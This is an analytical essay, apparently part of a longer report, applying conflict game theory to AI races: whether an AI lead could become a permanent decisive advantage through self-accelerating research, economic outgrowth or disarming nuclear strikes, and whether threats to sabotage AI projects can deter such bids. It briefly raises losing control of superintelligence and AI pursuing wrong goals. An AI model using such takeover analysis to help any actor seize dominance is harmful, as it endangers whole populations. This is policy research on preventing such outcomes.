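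### When more arms mean more destruction

In McBride and Skaperdas's basic model, arms make peace more expensive, but a fight destroys the same amount whether the two sides have spent almost nothing or almost everything on weapons. Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, object that this treats a fist fight as no less destructive than a fight with tanks and missiles. If heavier arms also make a fight more destructive, they give rivals a reason to avoid war as well as a reason to end an expensive peace.

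Smith and colleagues tested this with 108 subjects at George Mason University. Pairs competed for a prize worth 100 a round, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another. Each subject first bought up to five units of arms, saw how many the other had bought, and then chose whether to cooperate or fight. If either chose to fight, the better-armed subject was more likely to win. In one version, each unit of arms the pair bought reduced the prize by 10 in every round after a fight began. In the other, a fight reduced the prize by 10 a round however many arms they bought.

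A match lasted four rounds on average. When each unit of arms cost 10, keeping it for three more rounds of peace cost 30. Under the first rule, each unit would destroy 40 if the pair fought, so peace was the better choice at any level of arms. Under the second rule, fighting destroyed 40 in total however many arms there were, so fighting became the better choice once the pair had bought two units between them.

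Subjects chose to fight 37.5% of the time when the damage depended on their arms and 72.4% of the time when it didn't. Raising the price of a unit of arms from 10 to 30 also increased fighting, from 37.5% to 55%, provided that the damage depended on arms. The model predicts this increase because a more expensive armed peace is less worth keeping. This second finding is less secure because the experimenters rounded negative earnings up to zero, so some subjects could gamble without bearing the full loss. The rounding affected about 30% of cases at the higher price.

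Another weakness is that the main comparison changed the amount of destruction as well as its link to arms. When damage depended on arms, subjects bought about three units each, so a fight between two typical subjects would have destroyed around 60 of the 100 points in every round, compared with 10 under the fixed rule. The greater destruction may explain some or all of the difference in behaviour. A version with fixed damage of 60 would have separated the two effects.

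It is also unclear how far this result counters the argument about patience, since the chance of another round was the same in every version. The model makes two changes at once. Damage grows with arms, and it lasts for the rest of the game, whereas in McBride and Skaperdas's model the prize recovers after the fight. The permanence of the damage matters more for patient rivals. Suppose each unit of arms costs 10 a period to keep and destroys 10 if the rivals fight. If the damage lasts for one period, the rivals still fight when their discount factor is above 0.5, however heavily armed they are. If it is permanent, greater patience raises the loss by as much as it raises the savings on arms, so peace is better at any discount factor.

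The claim that patience makes conflict more likely therefore applies mainly when the damage from fighting is temporary and the gains last. A patient state has much less reason to fight if the war would permanently damage what it hopes to win.

### How far the experiments apply to states

The experiments give some evidence that the mechanism works on people who face the right incentives. They don't show whether states face those incentives, because the experimenters built them into the rules. The subjects knew the exact odds, the loser could never recover, and in McBride and Skaperdas's design neither side could reduce its arms.

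The stakes were also tiny. A subject who lost a fight in McBride and Skaperdas's first two sessions lost 30 points, worth 75 cents, and then received nothing for the rest of the match. Subjects started with 240 points so that nobody would go bankrupt. A government that loses a decisive war may lose its country's independence and many of its people's lives. In the same example, if the loser instead lost 60 points in every later round, an even chance of winning would be worth no more than peace in those rounds. The first round of fighting is also worse than peace, so no discount factor would make the fight worthwhile. Small stakes probably make a gamble on elimination look more attractive than it would to most leaders.

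Students may also behave differently from officials. Tingley suggests that experienced leaders might follow the model more closely, since his subjects moved towards it with practice. He also sees no clear reason why leaders would respond less to the length of the future. This is plausible, but his study did not test it.

Historical evidence could help, but it is hard to measure how much leaders care about the future. Tingley cites several political scientists who make this complaint, including Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy, who think political leaders, especially democratic ones, generally have short time horizons. If leaders do have short horizons, many governments may be less exposed to this danger than the very patient states in the models, though they would also benefit less from the ordinary shadow of the future.

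McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the First World War fits their argument. Misjudgement might explain why the war began, but by the time trench warfare had produced a stalemate, both sides knew a great deal about each other's strength and how destructive further fighting would be. They fought on anyway, perhaps because each still hoped for long-term dominance. This is only one possible interpretation, not a test of the argument. It contrasts with Axelrod's account of the same trenches, in which small units held their fire. Those units could not have won the war by attacking the men opposite, but their governments may have thought that one more offensive could settle the conflict for good.

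## Whether one lead could become permanent

A state tempted to break an agreement has to judge how likely the attempt is to settle the rivalry for good. In the running example, even very patient rivals can keep their agreement only if that chance, q, is no higher than about 0.22. Nobody can measure q for AI, but we can ask what would have to go right for such an attempt to succeed.

To make its lead permanent, a rival would have to pull well ahead in AI, keep others from copying the advance, turn the lead into military power and use that power before anyone stopped it. If each step had a 70% chance of success given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all four, q, would be about 0.24, too high for the agreement to last. At 65% per step, q would be about 0.18, and patient rivals could keep the agreement. Small differences in the estimates for each step can therefore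 lead people to opposite conclusions about whether cooperation is possible.

### AI research that speeds itself up

The best-known route to a permanent lead begins with AI systems that do AI research. Better systems would speed up the research, which would produce still better systems, and the cycle might repeat, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. A project that entered it a few months before its rivals might be far ahead by the time they did.

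How fast the cycle would run is uncertain. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025). They estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months, and they think automating the research could plausibly make this progress three to six times faster.

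*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also gives evidence against a runaway lead, citing Brundage and Werner on the diminishing returns from adding computing power and data. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) If each advance takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than staying ahead, especially since followers can train their own systems on the leader's outputs. Better algorithms might get around this limit, but their returns could diminish too. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson have published a reply to him.

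Even if research accelerated, the leader would have to keep the gains to itself, which is probably the weakest step on this route. Sytsma assumes that half of all software progress affects the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. With a fourfold speed-up, the gap then grows at about 50% a year on a logarithmic scale. The quarter is a simplifying assumption, and if only a tenth stayed with the leader, the rate would be about 20%.

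Theft could reduce the leader's share considerably. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels. At the highest, a developer can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that, as of 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. A state that stole a leading model would still need the skill to use and improve it, but it would skip much of the work of developing it.

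One reply is that secrets may become easier to keep. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human will know enough to leak it and no human spy will be able to get inside. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a sizeable head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might help developers secure their systems, but say this depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

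They also question how large a lead would have to be. Many people who favour racing seem to imagine that AI at some level of capability will dominate even AI one level below it. Progress may be more continuous. AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so being first would not be enough.

A state must also keep control of its AI to gain a decisive advantage from it. An intelligence explosion could produce a large enough lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would make keeping control less likely, because development would be faster and less cautious.

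### Leads in ideas and leads in time

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could arise even without a sudden jump. He considered a "soft takeoff", in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He suggested that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. At the faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He thought leads of that length were reasonably common and that a project might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

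In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of this argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead of a rival that gains 100 ideas a year, so its lead is one year. If everyone's progress then becomes ten times faster and the lead doubles to 200 ideas, the rival needs only about ten weeks to catch up.

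Whether a lead lasts depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the lead in time stays the same, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they speed up. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, both sides accelerate mostly because of that shared research, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

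Kokotajlo still believes a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He also thinks a single company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. Such a company might take over a government through lobbying and other political means, so it wouldn't need to defeat one in war.

When a reader asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". Both probably matter, because the lead in ideas determines how much better the leader's weapons could be, and the lead in time determines whether it can build and use them before the rival has them too. A fast takeoff could therefore give one side far better designs but almost no time to benefit from them.

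### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage by becoming overwhelmingly rich. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examines whether one country could come to produce more than 99% of global output. A country might do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI makes growth speed up, a country that starts earlier pulls further ahead for as long as the acceleration lasts. For example, if an economy takes four years to double, then two, then one, and so on, and a second economy of the same size follows the same path a year later, the ratio of the first economy's size to the second's keeps rising.

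| Years since the leader's growth took off | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7.5 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 7.75 | 32.0 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the ratio can keep rising even though the follower is never more than a year behind. The advantage might still be temporary, because growth can't accelerate forever. If both economies levelled off at the same limit, the follower would reach it a year after the leader. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that year to seize resources the follower needs or otherwise block the follower's growth.

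Trade and the spread of technology can close the gap sooner. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's analysis, summarises his conclusion this way: the leading country could outgrow the world, but only if it tried hard to. Davidson also sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force, so his conclusion is about what is economically possible and is not an estimate of q.

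### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma models the economic route in more detail. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that reinforces itself, so that the gap widens and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. His model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

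A lead in AI quality, use or hardware can widen the leads in the other two. Better AI is easier to put to use, and wider use produces experience that makes the AI better. Both raise income, which pays for more chips and data centres, and these allow still wider use. But the overall lead can also shrink as knowledge spreads, the leader runs out of new places to use its AI, and the follower builds its own hardware.

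Whether the lead lasts depends on which set of forces is stronger. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at a rate of 20% a year if nothing connected them. Let β be the yearly effect of the gap in use on the gap in quality, and ρ the effect in the other direction. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if

βρ > 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The lead closes if β and ρ are both 0.1, which gives a product of 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, which gives 0.09. The lead can therefore grow even when knowledge keeps leaking to the follower and AI research doesn't speed itself up.

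A shortage of hardware can stop a lead from growing without limit, because the leader can't use its AI as widely as it would like. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the feedback is strong enough that the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful, but the shortage keeps it within bounds. But a shortage can also protect the leader if the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

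Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The table gives the results for economies in which investment responds quickly to new opportunities.

| Head start | Lead tends to close | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
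| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

In this model, a longer head start widens the final gap but hardly changes how often the rival catches up, so the strength of the feedback matters more than the length of the initial lead.

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his numbers, so they are not real-world probabilities. He had no data for β and ρ, so he let each take any value from 0 to 1. If hardware is plentiful and both gaps close at 20% a year, the lead grows for about 83% of the possible pairs. The range for research also favours growth, because AI research speeds itself up in five eighths of it. Runs in which this happens produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. If they made up five eighths of all runs, as the range implies, only about 5% of the other runs produced such a gap.

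A 100-fold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In another growth model, RAND found that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster. If two economies started equal and differed only in this way, one would be about twice as rich as the other after 20 years. Many of the growing leads in Sytsma's simulations were even smaller, far short of world domination. In the runs where the gap stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average about 30% richer at the end.

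To estimate how quickly followers catch up, Sytsma relied on older technologies. Economists usually assume that the value of past research declines by about 15% a year, which would halve a lead in roughly five years. Smartphones took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. Building a semiconductor plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5, so a follower that lacks hardware may stay behind for years even after it copies the leader's software. These figures come from ordinary competition, in which firms sold what they invented, so they can't show how long a lead would last if a government tried to make it permanent.

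In the preface, Sytsma calls falling behind "essentially permanent", but in the conclusion he denies that the outcome is permanent or implies power to coerce others. The conclusion fits the model better. Leads grow without limit partly because the model keeps the strength of each effect constant. Sytsma notes that the gap would settle at a large but finite size if catching up became easier as it widened. Even with self-accelerating research, the 100-fold gaps took about ten years on average to appear, and the model leaves out the alliances and political responses that might emerge in that time.

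### New weapons and the loss of nuclear retaliation

Greater wealth and better AI do not by themselves remove a rival's ability to fight back. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove it by producing weapons as far ahead of today's as the 1991 coalition's were ahead of Iraq's. AI would first have to design these weapons, and the leader would then have to test them, manufacture them in large numbers and train its forces to use them.

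Manufacturing is probably the weakest step between a lead in AI and military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that an AI lead would quickly bring such dominance. If military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, a better design is of little use until factories have built enough weapons to that design. Robotics has advanced more slowly than other parts of AI, which may limit how fast those factories can work.

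A disarming strike on nuclear forces would need far fewer weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI might locate missiles and submarines that are now hard to find, and that fast autonomous weapons might destroy them and their command systems. A state that could do both might attack with much less fear of retaliation, even if its economy were no larger than its rival's.

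Such a strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one submarine survives, and one can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10%. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because a method of tracking submarines might work on all of them or on none. The attacker would have to be sure that its method worked without having tried it in war.

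Even a military victory might not bring lasting control. Mateusz, writing for the AI research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its political aims. But these examples support a narrower conclusion than his, because American forces brought down the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within about two months of attacking, and the long failures came when they tried to build stable replacements. A winner that can't govern its rival may still be able to keep it from rearming, which is enough to prevent punishment, though it would have to keep doing so for as long as it wanted its dominance to last.

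### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. No later state has had a comparable monopoly on such a powerful weapon.

The atomic bomb helped end the war with Japan. Afterwards, the US nuclear monopoly made it easier for Washington to shrink its army while promising to defend western Europe, but did not let it control Soviet policy. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1948 it backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and cut off the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning but did not use them, and supplied the city by air.

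At first the United States had few bombs and would have had to fly them a long way to their targets, while Soviet troops could probably have overrun much of western Europe. The nuclear monopoly therefore probably never met Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. American leaders also never tried to use it for world domination, so we can't tell from this case whether they were unable or unwilling to do so. The case does show that a state can hold a large, temporary military advantage without starting a war to make it permanent.

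The atomic bomb also shows how a lead can encourage others to catch up. Mateusz describes the Soviet bomb as a response to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic weapons, and to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A Soviet programme existed during the war, but it became much larger after Hiroshima. Even with detailed information from spies about the American design, it needed another four years to produce a bomb, partly because it had to make its own plutonium.

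An AI lead could be harder to keep than the American lead in atomic weapons, because a thief who copies an AI model can run it as soon as they have suitable hardware, whereas the Soviet Union had to build reactors before it could use what its spies had learned. But an AI lead could also be easier to keep. Owning atomic bombs did not make American scientists much faster at inventing the next weapon, but if AI speeds up research in every field, the leader could add new advantages while its rival was still copying the old ones.

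### Permanent dominance and the belief in it

A state decides whether to keep an agreement based on its estimate of q, which may be far from the true value. Suppose the real chance of permanent dominance is 5% but A believes it is 30%. A breaks the agreement because it expects doing so to bring an average of 3.7 a year after the first year. At the true 5% chance, the average is 1.45 a year, less than half of what cooperation would have brought. Mateusz warns of a similar outcome in an AI race, in which two states compete for a decisive advantage that neither can reach and end up in a dangerous standoff.

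Mistaken fear can have the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence, even if that impression is wrong. A state might therefore abandon an agreement although it has no hope of dominance and its rival cannot find its weapons.

The same uncertainty affects Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither side races. Because winning may not bring dominance, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised table, racing is still never worse than holding back. It brings the same payoff if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. A government slightly more optimistic about its chances would face the original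 dilemma again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and their argument relies more on the claim that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

A state can be tempted to seek dominance without believing it would be permanent. If a government is only moderately patient, a decade of dominance is almost as tempting as a permanent win. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent dominance is worth the attempt when q is above about 0.20. The threshold rises to about 0.30 if the victim recovers after ten years, as in the earlier example, and to about 0.57 if dominance lasts four years, as the American nuclear monopoly did.

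## What a threatened rival can do before dominance is complete

Once A is dominant, B can no longer punish it, so anything B does to deter an attempt has to take effect earlier. B can try to stop the attempt, which lowers q. Suppose A would succeed half the time if B did nothing, but B has a 60% chance of sabotaging the project first. Then q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, just below the critical probability of 0.22, and a patient enough A keeps the agreement. B can also make failure worse for A, which lowers N. If a failed attempt led to a war worth −5 a year to A, instead of an arms race worth 1, the critical probability would rise to 8/15, or about 0.53.

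In both cases A has to believe that B would really attack. But a state that is ready to attack may also do so when its rival has done nothing wrong.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way.

The model that Tingley tested comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In it, the rising state can't prevent war by promising to be generous later. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not an attack by its rival. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there anyway. Fearon argues that this made German leaders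 much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

In an example with invented numbers, A and B share something worth 1 a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so all years together are worth 10 today. B would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a lower chance from next year on. War destroys 20% of the value of this year and every later year, and the winner takes the rest. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to B.

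If B waits, the most A can do is give B everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year A sets the terms, and it offers B only what B could then expect from a war. If B's chance of winning has fallen by Δ, waiting is worth at most

1 + 9 × 0.8 × (0.5 − Δ) = 4.6 − 7.2Δ.

This is less than 4 if Δ is above about 0.08. B would therefore fight now rather than let its chance of winning fall from 50% to 41%. If that chance will fall to zero, waiting is worth at most 1, and B will fight unless war would destroy at least 80% of the value.

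These results depend on who sets the terms after the shift. Each year of peace saves the 0.2 that war would destroy, and so far A has kept all of it. In a similar model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the offers and keeps the saving, so it has less reason to fight.

| | A sets the terms after the shift | B sets the terms after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in B's chance of winning that still allows peace | 8 points | 33 points |
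| Share of value that war must destroy to deter B if its chance will fall to zero | 80% | 29% |

Powell also gives a general condition under which peace must fail. Let V be the total value of what the two states can share, and let M be the value that a state can secure for itself by fighting. War follows if

δM_A(next year) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left-hand side measures how much power shifts towards A in one year. The right-hand side is the amount the two states together save by not fighting. In the example, V is 10 and each side can secure 4 by fighting, so peace saves 2, and the shift exceeds 2 when Δ is above 0.33. Above that threshold, no bargaining procedure can keep the peace, because A can't credibly promise B enough. For very patient states, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of value that war destroys. If d is 20%, they fight whenever Δ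 exceeds 0.25.

The left-hand column of the table is probably the better guide to a decisive strategic advantage. A state on the verge of world domination could dictate terms. It could also expect to win any later war with few losses, so B would have little to bargain with.

### When nobody knows when the shift will come

Governments rarely know when a rival's new weapon will be ready. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this by giving each state some chance of acquiring the weapon in every period. They find that when one side already has it, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable.

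In the example, suppose A has the same chance each year of a breakthrough that would reduce B's chance of winning to zero. If A and B share equally until then, B attacks when the yearly chance of a breakthrough is above about 3%. If A gives B everything until then, B is willing to wait as long as that chance is below about 17%. A can therefore use concessions to delay an attack, but they would have to be very large.

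Bas and Coe use their model to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme. In June 1946, President Truman wrote a note to himself about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, yet he did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from getting its own. Other accounts emphasise that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one. Bas and Coe think the United States also held back because its officials expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did. If they are right, a threatened state may fail to act because it misjudges how quickly its rival is progressing.

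The state that is ahead can have a preventive motive too. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had recently acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes did this partly because the others would soon have muskets too. A country with a temporary lead in AI would also expect its relative power to decline and might be tempted to use the lead before it disappeared.

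Bas and Coe disagree with Fearon about what declining states fear. In Fearon's model, all future shifts favour the same side, so the declining state fears only a worse peace. In Bas and Coe's model, either side may get a new weapon first, and a state is more likely to attack now if it expects a war later anyway. Their model is closer to a race between two AI programmes, in which neither government can be sure who will be ahead.

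### The advantage of striking first

A rival that doesn't expect to grow weaker over time may still attack preemptively, because it would rather strike first than be struck. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. He argues that repeated interaction can't help them cooperate, however much they value the future, because a dead man can't retaliate. His argument is convincing for gunslingers who rarely miss, but it is too strong as a general rule, since patient rivals in the running example can cooperate as long as q is below 0.22.

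Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power, because a state that decides to keep talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys 20% of the value, two very patient states can't keep the peace when striking first instead of second raises the chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. For example, if each would win 65% of the time by attacking first and 35% if the other did, each could expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 a year from attacking. A settlement would have to give each at least that much to keep both from attacking, for a total of 1.04, but they have only 1 a year to share.

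Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has caused many wars on its own. European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first in July 1914, but they had already been living at peace with the same military technology. He thinks a first-strike advantage usually makes war more likely by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep. His argument from 1914 would not apply to a weapon that had only just appeared, because rivals would not yet have lived at peace with it.

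### Why a visible build-up may never begin

So far we have assumed that A grows stronger without deciding to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in the military. New weapons take time to build. If B can see the investment perfectly, it can deter A from starting to build them by threatening to attack before they are ready.

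In the example, an equal division is worth 5 to each state and a war this year is worth 4. Suppose A starts a programme that will leave B with nothing from next year. If B detects the programme, it attacks, because waiting would bring it only this year's 0.5. A then gets 4 instead of the 5 it would have had without the programme.

If A can hide the programme, it gets 0.5 this year and everything afterwards, for a total of 9.5. A will take the risk unless it thinks B has at least an 82% chance of discovering the programme in time. B knows this and may attack on suspicion. Waiting is worth 5 to B if there is no programme and 0.5 if there is one, so B prefers war once it thinks the chance of a programme is a little over one in five. If B attacked at that level of suspicion, most of the states it attacked would have no programme.

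Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear weapons programme that did not exist. A reader's comment on *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher's summary of their paper, mentions an objection by the political scientist David Lake, who asked where the uncertainty was if the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. The theory can survive this objection because it requires only that Washington could not observe what Iraq was doing, and leaders can be both certain and wrong. Iraq would be a poor example, though, if the administration wanted a war for other reasons and used the weapons as a justification.

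China had already acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, and the one remaining shift that worried Kocher was a Chinese navy able to operate around the world. He concluded that the United States could deter this because it would take decades and be easy to see. Parts of an AI programme are similarly slow and visible, since large data centres take years to build and use a great deal of power. But a state might also improve its software in secret and run it in existing data centres, and its rival might then have neither the evidence nor the time to respond.

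### Fear of the other side's fear

Two states can also end up fighting or racing when both would rather keep their agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called one version of this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knowing that the other is thinking the same way makes each more afraid of being shot.

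In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which the race would be so dangerous that each state would hold back if it were sure the other would. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

How much trust this takes depends on the payoffs. Suppose a state gains a by holding back when its rival also holds back, and loses b by holding back when its rival races. It should hold back if the chance that its rival will race is no higher than a/(a + b). With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a is 8 and b is 1, so a state should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that the other will race.

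But if a dangerous race is worth 1, then 0 is a mild payoff for a state that has lost its independence. If being left behind were worth −71 instead, b would be 72 and a 10% doubt would be enough to start a race. At −791, a 1% doubt would do so. Katzke and Futerman give an example closer to these harsher payoffs. In it, the United States believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it races.

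Scholars disagree about whether such fear reinforces itself. Fearon thinks two states that really prefer mutual restraint should be able to resolve it by talking, and he cites an earlier paper in which Powell denies that rational adversaries would be caught in Schelling's spiral. But talking may not be enough. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state that has already decided to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. Such a state would therefore also promise restraint, so its rival can't learn anything from the promise. This is one reason Katzke and Futerman want an agreement to include verification.

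If verification worked, it could remove this kind of fear. It would not by itself solve Fearon's problem of preventive war, because the states in his model already know everything about each other and still can't trust promises about the future.

### Threats to sabotage AI projects

The best-known proposal for deterring a bid for AI dominance is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage its AI project. They might begin by secretly interfering with the training of a model, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Because each state expects this, none makes the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI powers are already more or less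 in this position, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. A state trying to deter a rival's project has to act before the project succeeds, so in practice it is threatening a preventive attack. The logic is the same as in Debs and Monteiro's case of a visible investment, and the threat is likewise weaker if the investment is hidden.

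Katzke and Futerman see the same vulnerability mainly as a danger. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it kept its progress secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman consider the first condition inconsistent with the reason for racing and the second unlikely for such a large project. The third requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. A rival could also steal the leader's technology instead of attacking, so tighter security may protect the leader's advantage but also make an attack more likely.

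Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about the race, in which countries falling behind regularly entered direct military conflict. This shows that players find the reasoning persuasive, but a player can start a war much more easily than a government can.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, gives another reason for pessimism. It models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, played once, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each side's best move is to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" produced by AI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, all of which make the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers to both sides, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

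For Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, sabotage is a punishment that keeps states from racing, whereas in Root's first game it is the best way to compete. A threat deters only if restraint makes the attack less likely, so if B will sabotage A's projects whatever A does, A has no reason to hold back. Root's results follow from the payoffs he gives the two countries, so they don't establish that sabotage would be worthwhile in every case. But they do show that the ability to sabotage a rival isn't enough to deter it.

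### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Attacking a nuclear power's most valuable project could start a nuclear war, so A may not believe that B would do it. Katzke and Futerman reply that B might expect a limited attack to stay limited, because B could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and A would also want to avoid nuclear war.

The example gives a rough idea of when a threat of sabotage is credible. Suppose A's project has a probability q of leaving B with nothing from next year, and otherwise the two keep sharing equally. Doing nothing is then worth 5 − 4.5q to B. Suppose also that sabotage would certainly stop the project, but has a probability w of starting a nuclear war in which B loses everything. Sabotage is then worth 5(1 − w), so B prefers it if w is below 0.9q. B would accept up to a 27% risk of nuclear war if it thought the project had a 30% chance of success,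 but only up to a 4.5% risk if it thought the chance was 5%.

The threat is therefore most credible to people who already believe in decisive strategic advantage. Its credibility also depends on whether B's leaders would rather be dominated than destroyed. If they value nuclear war at −20 and domination at 0, they will accept only about a 5% risk when q is 30%, and less than 1% when q is 5%. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their own survival first and treat being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. But many governments might consider losing most of their population far worse than losing power.

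### Attacking too early or too late

B has to act after it has good reason to believe that A is attempting a breakout and before A can defend itself. If superintelligence arrives gradually, B has time to act, but at any point it may seem reasonable to wait another month. If it arrives suddenly, B may learn of the breakthrough only when it is too late. Katzke and Futerman think a sudden jump is the more likely route to a decisive advantage, partly because rivals could see a gradual advance coming and interfere. A sudden jump would also make a threat of sabotage hardest to carry out in time.

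*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. The two are hard to separate if states attack on suspicion, because the ambiguity makes it possible to attack an innocent rival. How much warning B would get depends on what inspectors and intelligence agencies can detect.

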